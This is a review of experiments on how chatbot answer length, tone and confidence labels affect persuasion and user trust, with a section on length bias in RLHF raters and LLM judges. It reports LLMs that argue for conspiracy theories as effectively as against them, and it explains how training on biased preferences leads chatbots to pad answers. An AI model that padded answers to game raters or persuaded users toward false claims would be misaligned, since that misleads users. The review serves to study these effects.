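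But nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. Conversations with more claims also had more words, came from different models and may have differed in other ways that help persuasion. The close fit also uses averages for whole groups of conversations, which hide nearly all of the variation among individuals. And a good fit would not show that people weighed the claims, because some may have been impressed just by how many there were, as uninvolved readers seem to have been when given nine arguments instead of three.

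The sizes don't quite add up either. At 0.30 points per claim, losing 25 claims should have cost the AI 7.5 points, and it lost 4.2. The first few claims may do more than later ones, which is why the analysis of the debater experiment uses the logarithm of the count:

$$\text{persuasive effect} = a + b\,\ln(\text{claims})$$

On this curve, each halving of the claim count reduces the chatbot's influence by the same number of points. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so the 4.2-point drop implies about 2.6 points per halving. A limit that cut a chatbot from 36 claims to 18 would therefore reduce its influence as much as one that cut it from 6 to 3.

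The coached debaters' result is harder to explain. They made about 5 claims per conversation and the constrained AI made about 12, so by the same curve they should have been more than 3 points less persuasive. But they were about as persuasive as the AI, with a confidence interval for the difference of −1.7 to 1.6. Perhaps the debaters chose better facts or answered objections more directly. Or perhaps some of the AI's loss of persuasiveness came from the delay, in which case the curve is flatter than this calculation assumes.

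### Accurate and inaccurate claims

For advice that may be wrong, it matters whether false claims persuade as well as true ones. The 2025 study tested this by predicting the average change in opinion for each version of the AI from two counts, the total number of claims ($T$) and the number of inaccurate ones ($I$):

$$\text{change in opinion} = b_0 + b_1 T + b_2 I$$

An accurate claim adds 1 to $T$ and changes opinion by $b_1$. An inaccurate claim adds 1 to both counts, so it changes opinion by $b_1 + b_2$. $b_2$ would be positive if inaccurate claims were more persuasive than accurate ones, and negative if people recognized them as false. None of the three studies in the paper found a significant positive $b_2$. The debater experiment likewise found that accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally.

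So participants seem to have been no better at resisting false claims than true ones. A length limit that cuts both kinds of claim should therefore weaken misleading and sound arguments to a similar degree. Steyvers and colleagues found the same problem with users' confidence, which rose with answer length whether the answer was right or wrong.

However, the accuracy of a model's claims doesn't show whether its advice is correct. A model can support a bad recommendation with true but one-sided facts, or a good one with an invented statistic. Policy questions such as whether to return museum objects to other countries have no correct answer, so the experiment can't measure an overreliance rate.

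Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, used conclusions that are much easier to call right or wrong. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM that argued either for it or against it. The LLM could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. People who talked to the LLM promoting the theory rated the LLM as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people who talked to the one debunking it, which suggests that feeling informed is a poor guide to whether advice is sound.

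The same paper reports another restriction that did affect persuasion toward true and false conclusions differently. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. For reducing deference to wrong advice in particular, limiting what a model may assert looks more promising than limiting how much it writes, at least if the model follows the instruction.

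Asking a model for more facts can lower its accuracy. In the 2025 study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to provide information, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. That is roughly ten inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about two. Asking for fewer words wouldn't necessarily reverse this, since a model can drop true claims as easily as false ones.

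### Two changes at once

Limiting length and speed together made sense because the researchers wanted to know whether the AI's advantage came from how much it could write in a given time. For anyone considering a length limit, though, combining the two is the experiment's main weakness, because the effect of length can't be separated from that of speed. A designer can make a chatbot brief, but few users would wait a minute and a half for two or three sentences.

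The delay could have made the AI less persuasive, because people who wait 92 seconds between messages may get bored, look at something else or lose track of the conversation. They also have time to think of objections. In the experiment by Srinivasan and Thomason, a wait of only ten seconds reduced overreliance without any change to the text. But the delay could also have made the AI more persuasive. It probably helped the AI pass for a person, and people may listen more to someone who appears to be thinking about what they wrote.

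The 4.2-point drop could therefore be a 2-point drop from brevity plus a 2.2-point drop from the delay, or a 6-point drop from brevity partly offset by a 1.8-point gain because the AI seemed human. Separating these effects would take two more versions of the AI, one that wrote short messages at once and one that wrote long messages slowly. An experiment that halved the length of a debunking chatbot's messages comes closer to testing length alone.

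The limit also applied to each message rather than to the whole conversation. Over six turns, the constrained AI wrote about 330 words, which is as long as many ordinary chatbot answers. A user who stops after one 55-word reply sees far less. In the 2025 study, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points more than a single 200-word message did, which gives some idea of how much the extra turns matter.

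### An AI told to persuade

The models in the debater experiment had instructions to persuade people with information, so nearly everything they wrote supported one side. An ordinary chatbot asked about the pension age would probably give arguments for and against raising it. Shortening that answer might remove arguments against its conclusion as well as those in favour, so it could have a much smaller effect on the reader, or even the opposite effect.

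The participants also differed from people seeking advice, because many disagreed with the policy at the start and the researchers paid them to take part. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who initially supported the policy less, and somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 for those who knew more). Wood and her colleagues found a similar pattern in their experiment, where longer messages mainly persuaded the least knowledgeable students. But the 7.0 and 5.4 figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show that a length limit would protect less knowledgeable people most.

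Most of the persuasive effect had faded, for AI and human persuaders alike, when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, about ten months after most of the debater conversations. The 2025 study found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. If only a fifth of the original effect survives, the 4.2 points that the constraint removed shrink to less than one. That makes the constraint much less important for political opinions, which people may not act on until an election. But someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose will probably act on the answer the same day, before the effect fades.

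### Opinions and petitions

Even the immediate effect on opinions may be a poor guide to what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people in the UK to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. In the second of two experiments, the researchers compared eight strategies. One was to provide facts about the issue, which had worked best in 2025. Others had the model help people plan how they would act, or ask for small commitments before larger ones.

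Providing facts was again among the best ways to change people's opinion of a petition, but it was the worst of the eight strategies at getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points compared with a neutral chat, while a strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7. Strategies that people said taught them more also changed opinions more (a correlation of 0.85 across the eight strategies), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.16). Both correlations were almost the same in the first experiment, which used 15 combinations of model and instructions.

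This weakens the case for a length limit as a way to change behaviour. The constraint in the debater experiment mainly reduced the number of facts and the feeling of having learned something, and neither was associated with more signing. A chatbot limited to 55 words could still ask someone to sign, and might get as many signatures as one that wrote 294. But the correlations are imprecise because they come from only eight strategies, all of which had a substantial effect.

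The reason may be that the two outcomes involve different people. Opinions changed most among those who had not supported the petition, while signing rose most among those who already did. Supporters needed a prompt to act more than they needed another fact. People who ask a chatbot for advice may be more like the non-supporters, because they often lack the information they need to decide. Facts could then affect what they do as well as what they think.

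The AI's factual messages did have a large effect on behaviour in the final study of the debater paper, in which Claude Opus 4.6 competed with professional fundraisers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI was told to explain what a donation achieves. It raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat, while the fundraisers raised it by 6.4 pence. The study did not include a short or slow version of the AI, so we can't tell whether the constraint that removed its lead over the debaters would also have reduced donations.

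## A debunking chatbot told to be brief

The debater experiment both shortened and delayed an AI's messages. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) shortened a chatbot's messages without delaying them. The chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and it was about as effective with half the words.

### One change at a time

In the first of two experiments, US adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. GPT-4 summarized each belief in one sentence, such as that the moon landings were staged on Earth. Each person rated their sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis covers the 1,290 people who rated it at least 50, with an average rating of 81.8. They then chatted for three rounds with GPT-4, which had been given their reasons beforehand and told to change their minds.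 Afterwards they rated the same sentence again, so a change from 80 to 65 would count as a fall of 15 points.

The researchers randomly assigned people to the ordinary chatbot or one of seven variations. They told the Concise version to keep its responses "as short as possible while still being persuasive". The No Facts version had to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false. The Just-the-Facts version was instructed to inform people rather than persuade them.

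| Version | Words per conversation | Factual claims per conversation | Average fall in belief | Believers who ended below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,226 | 26.2 | 10.9 | 16.5% |
| Just-the-Facts | 1,340 | 33.2 | 11.6 | 17.5% |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 13.8 | 19.5% |
| No Facts | 829 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 5.7% |

### Half the words, about the same effect

Adjusted for people's starting beliefs, the fall was 2.7 points larger with the Concise chatbot than with the ordinary one. The 95% credible interval runs from 1.5 points smaller to 6.9 points larger, so there may be no real difference. The Bayes factor was 4.4 in favour of no difference, which is moderate evidence. The factor depends on how large an effect one thought plausible beforehand, and it ranged from 2.1 to 8.5 under the other assumptions the researchers tried.

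Only 137 people talked to the Concise chatbot, compared with 333 for the ordinary one. With these sample sizes, the true difference had to be about 6.8 points, more than 60% of the ordinary chatbot's effect, for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A 3-point drop in the effect would usually have gone undetected.

The result is more informative than that calculation, which covers only what the experiment was likely to detect before anyone ran it. Because the Concise chatbot had a slightly larger effect, a large loss of influence is unlikely. The biggest loss compatible with the data is 14% to 19% of the ordinary effect, depending on the statistical method. Halving the length might have reduced the chatbot's influence by up to a fifth, but probably not by half.

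The model cut rapport-building more than evidence. The researchers had GPT-4o rate each opening message for 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five types. The Concise messages scored 1.12 standard deviations lower than the ordinary ones on building rapport and finding common ground, but 0.35 lower on facts and evidence. They had half as many words and a third fewer claims, so they contained about 40% more claims per 100 words (3.0 instead of 2.2).

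The wording of the instruction probably helped, because telling a model to stay persuasive makes it more likely to keep its best evidence. A user who just asks for a short answer gives no such guidance, and a strict word cap could also force out more evidence. The Concise replies still averaged nearly 200 words each, which many users would not call short.

### More words and fewer facts

The No Facts chatbot wrote 40% more than the Concise one but had far less effect. Ratings fell by 3.8 points with the No Facts chatbot, about 7 points less than with the ordinary chatbot, with a Bayes factor of 11 in favour of a real difference. Some of that fall would probably have happened without any argument, since people in the second experiment who chatted about an unrelated topic lowered their ratings by 1.4 points.

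Without evidence to draw on, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. One person believed the US government had destroyed the Twin Towers. The model told them about the heartache of the victims' families, and their rating stayed at 60. In written comments, 24% of people in this group called the replies superficial or off topic, compared with 4% of those who talked to the other versions.

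This is the best evidence that cutting claims matters more than cutting words, but the No Facts instruction also ruled out logical argument and alternative explanations, so the missing facts may account for only part of the loss. Costello and colleagues warn that the Concise and No Facts versions differ in kind. Comparing them therefore can't establish that a chatbot needs somewhere between 7 and 18 claims to be persuasive.

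The Just-the-Facts chatbot made about a quarter more claims than the ordinary one but had no detectably greater effect on belief. Across 1,963 conversations from both experiments, each additional specific factual claim was associated with essentially no extra change in belief (between 0.10 points less and 0.09 points more). Hackenburg and colleagues found a gain of 0.30 points per claim in 2025, but they compared randomly assigned instructions rather than individual conversations. Comparing individual conversations could hide a benefit of extra facts, because stubborn believers may draw more facts out of a chatbot by arguing with it.

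Costello and colleagues suggest that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount. The differences between theories fit that idea. Among people who talked to a chatbot that used evidence, belief in a staged moon landing fell by about 21 points. Belief in theories about MKUltra, a CIA mind-control programme that really existed, did not fall, though only 17 people named such a theory.

### A single message

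In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, some people had the full three-round conversation and others read one message tailored to their reasons. The message contained 18.8 claims on average, compared with 42.6 in the conversation. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message and 14.6 after the conversation. Relative to people who chatted about something unrelated, the message had about 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%).

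The conversation probably had a modest advantage. The analysis gave a 97% probability that it worked better, although the Bayes factor was 2.1 in favour of no difference. The Bayes factor compares no difference with a wide range of possible differences, most of them much larger than 3 points, so it can favour no difference even when there is a small one.

People often ask a chatbot one question, read the answer and leave, and a single message is closer to that use. Limiting the number of replies here removed more than half of the claims but left most of the influence.

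### How much depended on trusting AI

If people had changed their minds mainly because they deferred to AI, those who distrusted it should have changed very little. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with two earlier ones, for a total of 2,594 people. Before the conversation, everyone rated their trust in "new AI technologies like ChatGPT" on a seven-point scale. The chatbot lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust (one standard deviation below average), 14.1 points at average trust and 17.4 points among people with fairly high trust. Each extra point on the trust scale was associated with a drop in belief about 2.1 points larger.

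So people who were wary of AI still changed their minds about three quarters as much as the average person. Nobody assigned people to trust AI, and those who do may differ in other ways, such as being easier to persuade. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, a 955-person experiment by Boissin and colleagues (2025), instead varied whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. Beliefs fell by similar amounts in both groups.

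Both results suggest that most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote. If so, a length limit that leaves the evidence in place would do little to reduce the effect. It could still change how expert the chatbot seems, but Costello and colleagues do not report perceived expertise for the short and long versions.

### Comparing the two shortened persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that the constrained AI in the debater experiment lost about 30% of its effect. Its conversations had almost as many turns as before (6.4 instead of 6.5), so people leaving early does not explain the loss. The table compares that experiment with the Concise chatbot and includes some figures calculated from the published ones.

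| | Concise debunker | Constrained debater |
|---|---|---|
| Words cut | 52% | 81% |
| Claims cut | 32% | 68% |
| Words left per message | about 196 | 55 |
| Added delay | None | About 92 seconds per message |
| Topic | A conspiracy theory the person believed | A UK policy |
| Conversations with the shortened AI | 137 | 1,396 |
| Loss detectable with 80% power | 6.8 points | About 2 points |
| Change in effect | 2.7 points more (1.5 less to 6.9 more) | 4.2 points less (2.8 to 5.5 less) |

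The two results conflict less than they seem to. The debater experiment made a much deeper cut and could detect a much smaller loss. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If the constrained AI lost its 4.2 points entirely because it made fewer claims, each halving of the claim count cost it about 2.6 points. The same rule then predicts a loss for any other cut:

$$\text{predicted loss} = 2.6 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{claims before}}{\text{claims after}}\right)$$

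If the loss was entirely due to having fewer words, each halving of the word count cost about 1.7 points.

| Version of the debunker | Loss predicted from claims | Loss predicted from words | Observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.5 | 1.8 | −2.7 (−6.9 to 1.5) |
| No Facts | 4.9 | 1.0 | 7.2 (2.8 to 11.4) |
| Single message | 3.1 | – | 2.8 (−0.1 to 5.7) |

Both rules predict a loss for the Concise chatbot that is too small for the experiment to detect reliably, so its result provides little evidence about whether words or claims matter more. The No Facts chatbot is a better test of the two rules, because its loss was much larger than the word rule predicts and roughly what the claim rule predicts. The claim rule's prediction is also close for the single message.

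These predictions rest on the big assumption that a point of belief in a conspiracy theory is equivalent to a point of agreement with a policy. They also assume that the delay caused none of the constrained AI's loss. If waiting 92 seconds for each reply caused some of it, both rules would predict smaller losses, and the Concise result, which is at the edge of what they allow, would fit them better.

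### Why the topic might matter

Hackenburg and colleagues list several reasons why more claims might persuade people more, and say that their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little persuasion. People might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person.

That last possibility would explain why a debunker can afford to make fewer claims. Suppose each claim has a probability $q$ of being the one that changes a person's mind. The chance that at least one of $n$ claims succeeds is

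$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

In a policy debate, where the persuader may not know what the person cares about, $q$ might be 5%. Cutting 37 claims to 12 would then lower the chance of success from 85% to 46%. The debunking chatbot had each person's reasons before it wrote anything, so $q$ might be 15%. Cutting 26 claims to 18 would then lower the chance only from 99% to 95%. These values of $q$ are invented, but they show how the same mechanism could produce a large loss in one experiment and almost none in the other.

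Another difference between the topics is that a single fact can be enough to refute a claim about how a flag moved on the moon, whereas someone deciding whether to raise the pension age has to weigh many considerations. People also knew that the debunker was an AI, while the debaters' partners weren't told what they were talking to. The experiments can't separate the effects of these differences from those of the delay or the size of the cut. A useful next experiment would give the debunker the debater's limit of 55 words per message, with no delay. If the debunker kept its full effect, the topic or the tailoring would be the most likely reason for the difference, but if it lost a third of its effect, the most likely reason would be the size of the cut.

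### When the chatbot is wrong

Brevity didn't stop people from accepting correct advice. A web-searching model judged about 70% of the theories in the first experiment to be false or mostly false. Among the people who believed one of these, belief fell by an average of 16.3 points with the Concise chatbot and 13.4 with the ordinary one.

The experiment can't give an overreliance rate, because the chatbot always argued against the theory and was usually right. The result also doesn't suggest that brevity would protect people from a chatbot that was wrong. A model defending a false conclusion could also drop the pleasantries and keep its most convincing claims, and people might not notice that those claims were false. In the debater experiment, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt that the persuader had made things up.

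## Wording, tone and labels: what else moves trust

The Concise debunking chatbot used less rapport-building and fewer words, and it stayed about as persuasive. A chatbot could also keep a friendly, confident manner in a very short answer. If people respond mainly to the manner, a length limit would leave much of an answer's authority intact.

Jones and colleagues' one-line hint read only "The correct answer is: A". It gave no reason and expressed no doubt, yet some people switched to its answer even when it was wrong.

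### A friendly chatbot with false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got false information back, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The chatbot's style was highly conversational for some people and less conversational for others. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports for Penn State that people found the false information more credible when it came from the more conversational chatbot.

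With about 240 people for each style, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of only a quarter of a standard deviation, so the effect could be real but small.

The difference could also be partly due to length. Greetings, acknowledgements and follow-up questions add words, so a conversational reply is usually longer than a plain one with the same content. Unless the two versions had equal word counts, the comparison can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of length.

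In *Users' perception of chatbot language fluency and hallucination*, a 2026 experiment at Radboud University, readers saw conversations with a chatbot that was either fluent or curt and either made false statements or didn't. They rated a fluent chatbot that made errors about as well as a curt one that made none. Curt replies are usually short, so brevity may have lowered the accurate chatbot's rating.

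The flood-budget experiment by Yazan and colleagues kept length almost constant across tones. Warmth made the assistant less persuasive without contextualization and more persuasive with it, so tone can affect persuasion even when length barely changes.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin even report a benefit from politeness, in an experiment built around a difficult quiz. Politeness differs from a conversational style, since a chatbot can be both polite and formal. People taking a quiz also have a reason to want the right answer, which may make them less easily swayed by tone than people trying out a new health assistant.

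Liao and Sundar have changed their explanation for their result. In a conference version with the same design and number of participants, they credited a feeling of social presence, the sense of dealing with another person. In the later journal version, they say a conversational style works by suppressing the "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. Either effect could occur in a two-sentence reply, because a chatbot needs very few words to sound human. The constrained AI in the debater experiment seemed more human than the ordinary one, although its delayed replies may have contributed.

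Everyone in the health experiment received false information, so the experiment can't show whether a plainer style would also make people doubt good advice. If the plainer style lowered belief in true and false answers equally, it would have the same drawback as removing explanations.

### A warning or a button

Liao and Sundar also varied how people could verify the answer. One group had no way to verify it, and a second saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. A third group had to click a verification button before continuing, and a fourth could choose whether to click one. The icon alone did not lower trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and they were also less likely to accept the false claims as accurate.

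When clicking was optional, nearly half of the participants clicked. They may have been more suspicious to begin with, so the tool may not have caused their lower trust. The required click avoids this problem because nobody in that group chose whether to verify. An optional tool also has a smaller average effect. If verifying lowers a person's credibility rating by 1 point and half of users do it, the average falls by half a point, and the users who never click are no better protected than before.

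General warnings can lower trust without helping people decide what to do. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)* tested messages about the risks of using LLMs for health information. People who saw a message trusted LLMs less on every part of the trust questionnaire than people who saw none, but they were about equally confident in deciding when to rely on an LLM. That confidence was fairly high in all five groups. A warning that chatbots make mistakes gives people a reason to be careful in general, but it doesn't help them tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

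### Short wrong answers that people believed

A label on each answer could be more useful if it showed how likely that answer was to be right. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested such labels on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw a screenshot of one question with either a correct or a wrong answer from a chatbot.

| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
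|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly, keep out of direct sun | Water every day, place in direct sun |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with 4 N | 2 metres per second squared | 8 metres per second squared |
| Dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug | Start at 100 mg twice daily | Start at 500 mg twice daily |

Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a confidence rating, shown as a small label, a more prominent bubble or a percentage (85% or 30%). Another group saw icons for the sources, and a further group saw the icons and a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Everyone had to look at the screenshot for at least 30 seconds before rating it.

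The plant and drug answers were only about 25 to 55 words long, yet people believed the wrong ones almost as much as the right ones. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), they rated correct answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. This is an AUC of roughly 0.55, meaning that people distinguished right from wrong answers about as poorly as Steyvers and colleagues found with much longer explanations. People still gave the short answers considerable authority, but the experiment didn't include longer versions, so it can't show how much brevity reduced trust, if at all.

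Showing the working in the physics answer seems to have made people feel better able to judge it without making them clearly better at doing so. In the wrong version, the working multiplied the force by the mass instead of dividing by it. People rated the physics answers as giving more information for judging accuracy (3.54 out of 5) than the plant answers (3.37) or the drug answers (3.31). But among people who saw a confidence indicator, the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers did not differ significantly by topic.

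### What a confidence label is worth

Warren and colleagues showed high and low confidence on both right and wrong answers, so the indicators carried no information about which answers were right. They still affected people's accuracy ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, answers marked high confidence had an average accuracy rating of 3.77, and those marked low confidence 3.62. The averages for correct and incorrect answers in the same group were also 3.77 and 3.62.

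These figures give a rough idea of what a more accurate label would do. Suppose a share $a$ of the labels are right, meaning high on correct answers and low on wrong ones. Because the effects of the label and of correctness showed no significant interaction, they can simply be added:

$$\text{gap between right and wrong answers} \approx 0.15 + 0.15\,(2a-1)$$

With random labels ($a = 0.5$), the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers stays at 0.15 points. It would rise to 0.24 if the labels were right 80% of the time and disappear if they were always wrong. Even with perfect labels, people would rate wrong answers only 0.30 points lower than right ones, at least if they had no experience of how accurate the labels were.

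The gap of 0.15 is less than 4% of a five-point scale, a much weaker effect than stated certainty had in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, where "not sure" wording lowered confidence by about 25 points out of 100. One likely reason is that each person here saw a single answer, so nobody could compare a confident label with a doubtful one. If being able to compare answers enlarges the effect of certainty this much, it may also have enlarged the effect of length in experiments that showed the same people long and short answers.

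People also disagreed about what the labels meant. In interviews with eight AI users before the experiment, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant "you double-checked, you verified", so she wouldn't need to check. If users read it that way, a two-word label could do more harm than a long explanation, because they wouldn't check the answer at all. Most interviewees preferred percentages to words, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, so lower trust was not necessarily a bad result.

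### After people learned the truth

The researchers then revealed whether the chatbot's answer had been correct, and people rated it again. The kind of indicator no longer made a significant difference to trust. Correctness, which had barely affected trust before, now accounted for nearly half of the variation.

| Once people learned that the answer was | Average change in trust (1 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|
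| Correct | up 0.45 |
| Wrong | down 1.42 |

The labels' effects vanished after the researchers told people the truth, when people no longer needed a label to judge the answer, so this result doesn't show that labels don't matter. The first rating is closer to the situation of someone who asks a chatbot for a drug dose, since they usually act before learning whether the answer was right. The second rating is more relevant to whether people come back to the chatbot.

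Trust also fell more, on average, after high-confidence answers (by 0.57) than after low-confidence ones (by 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error harshly because it breaks the expectation that the indicator created. Alternatively, the high-confidence indicator may have raised trust at first, and the reveal only removed that increase. If people punish misplaced confidence, a developer has a reason to avoid it, but if their trust only returns to where it would have been, overstating confidence does the developer little harm.

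### When people question an answer in real conversations

All of these experiments told people what to look at and then asked for a rating. Biswas and Lin instead studied what users did unprompted. They separated replies that check the chatbot's answer ("What is your source?") from replies that challenge it ("No, the deadline is Monday"). They then estimated how much more common each kind of reply was, relative to accepting the answer and moving on, after answers with each of eleven features. A figure of 1.23 in the table means the ratio of checking to accepting was 23% higher after answers with that feature.

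| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses part of the request | 1.83 | 2.09 |
| States limits or conditions | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Suggests verifying the information | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Appeals to research, experts or reports | 1.18 | 1.07 |
| Hedges | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Expresses strong certainty | 0.96 | 1.08 |

In the laboratory, confident wording made people more confident in an answer. In these conversations, confident wording had no clear association with checking, and users were slightly more likely to challenge answers that used it. Users also questioned answers more when the chatbot appealed to authority. These are only associations, and a chatbot may cite experts or insist that it is certain because the user has already objected.

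The user's task predicted questioning better than the features of the answer did. Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, the researchers selected the 10% with the most questioning, where users checked or challenged at least 71% of the time. This group included about 14% of technical-help conversations and 12% of information-seeking ones, compared with 5% of writing conversations. This may be because users can tell something is wrong when their code still crashes after they follow the advice, but may have nothing to check in a birthday message they asked for.

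Transcripts also miss most of the ways people verify answers. Warren and colleagues conducted a separate survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, and 95% said they verified answers at least some of the time but not always. The most common method was to look for more information online.

Answer length was not one of the eleven features. Biswas and Lin used word count only to adjust the other estimates and did not report an estimate for length itself. They also tested how well different sets of information predicted what a user would do next. Adding answer length and markers for cut-off text raised the AUC from 0.615 to 0.621. Length added very little to what the topic, the model and the other features already predicted, but this doesn't rule out a causal effect.

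A direct estimate of the effect of length would also be hard to interpret. The checking category includes asking what a claim is based on, which short answers often leave out. If users checked short answers more, they might have trusted them less, or they might only have wanted what the chatbot had left out, as many people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues seem to have done.

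## Length bias in human ratings and in model judges

Chatbots write long answers partly because of how developers compare and train them. To compare two chatbots, a developer can show people an answer from each and ask which is better. The public website Chatbot Arena does this with visitors' own questions, without naming the models. Developers can also have an LLM choose, which is much cheaper. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) paid about $0.05 per comparison, a fifteenth of what they estimated a human rater would cost.

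Leaderboards use raters' choices between pairs of answers to rank chatbots, and developers also use these choices in training. Raters have a length bias if they favour the longer answer by more than its quality warrants. Training on biased choices can make a chatbot's answers longer for every user. The bias might also mean that people give longer answers more authority, although a rater can choose an answer without believing it.

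### How a mild preference becomes a habit

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$, so that the scores predict which answer people picked:

$$P(\text{A picked over B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

In the second stage, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to raise its scores. No person needs to read these answers.

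Suppose raters see many pairs of equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. To predict this, the reward model has to score the longer answer 0.41 higher, because ln(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. Padding an answer can then raise its score by 0.41. Training pushes the chatbot toward the highest score it can get, so it will tend to pad nearly all of its answers, not just 60% of them. Developers can limit this by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but the chatbot can still favor long answers much more strongly than the raters did.

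A Manning book on RLHF uses "chattiness" to describe the growing length of answers from models trained this way, along with habits such as heavy formatting. A bias can have an effect even if it is rare in the training data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, biasing less than 1% of the data was enough to produce a significant format bias.

When an LLM replaces the human raters, its preferences shape the chatbot in the same way. People, model judges and reward models have different biases, and each can affect the length of a chatbot's answers.

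### People pick longer answers

Some of the most relevant votes come from people who were already using a chatbot. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a chat platform that sometimes offers users two answers instead of one during a conversation. Answers that were 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than the alternative won 67% of the time, and answers that were 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. But that difference in length is far more than most limits would remove, and the win rates don't adjust for the quality of the answers.

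Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, even after Scale AI adjusted for length and formatting. The company suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of more thorough work. If so, the delay in the debater experiment may have offset part of the effect of the AI's short messages. But Scale AI did not assign the delays at random, so something else about the slower models could explain the preference.

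Researchers disagree about whether people or model judges favour length more. In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) collected about 90,000 human ratings of chatbot answers to questions about health, finance and local culture in ten Indian languages, and had GPT-4 judge the same answers. When one answer was 40 to 100 words longer than the other, GPT-4 picked it about 60% of the time, and people picked it slightly more often. When the gap exceeded 100 words, the preference weakened for both. Watts and colleagues suspect that some of the longest answers contained gibberish, since the models were weak in these languages. If so, raters noticed when the extra text was bad.

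Saito and colleagues had found the opposite in an older set of English conversations. People tended to prefer the longer answer, and GPT-4 preferred it even more. When people chose the shorter answer, GPT-4 often still chose the longer one.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), the newest comparison, suggests that whether model judges favour longer answers more than people do depends on the judge. In this multilingual test, the judges favoured longer answers by an average of 4.7 percentage points more than people did. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured longer answers about 2 points less than people did. When people had called a pair a tie and the judge had not, the judge picked the longer answer 54% of the time in Yoruba and 79% in Spanish. Among the languages tested, people preferred longer answers most often in Hindi, which is also one of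 the languages in the study by Watts and colleagues.

Differences in how often raters declare ties may also explain some of the disagreement. People in the Indian study declared more ties than GPT-4 did, so the pairs where they picked a winner probably differed more clearly in quality. If the better answer was usually the longer one, people would look more length-biased than GPT-4 even if they weren't.

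### Longer answers are often better

A preference for longer answers is a bias only if the extra length adds too little. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of the pairs, and people picked the better one 66.9% of the time. Raters who went only by length would have done much better, so these raters evidently considered something else. But we can't tell from their picks how much length influenced them, because the longer output was almost always the better one.

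The researchers then reversed the lengths by having twelve of the original annotators compare the best outputs with new, longer versions of weaker ones. This design is better, but *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that it still doesn't separate length from quality. A model that lengthens a weak output may also add useful analysis or change the quality in other ways.

Evidence about model judges often has the same weakness. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges picked the longer of two summaries in about 74% of pairs where they had a preference, although the winning summaries were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Thirteen words are enough to include one more fact from the article, so some of those picks may have been right.

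### Five judges and some padding

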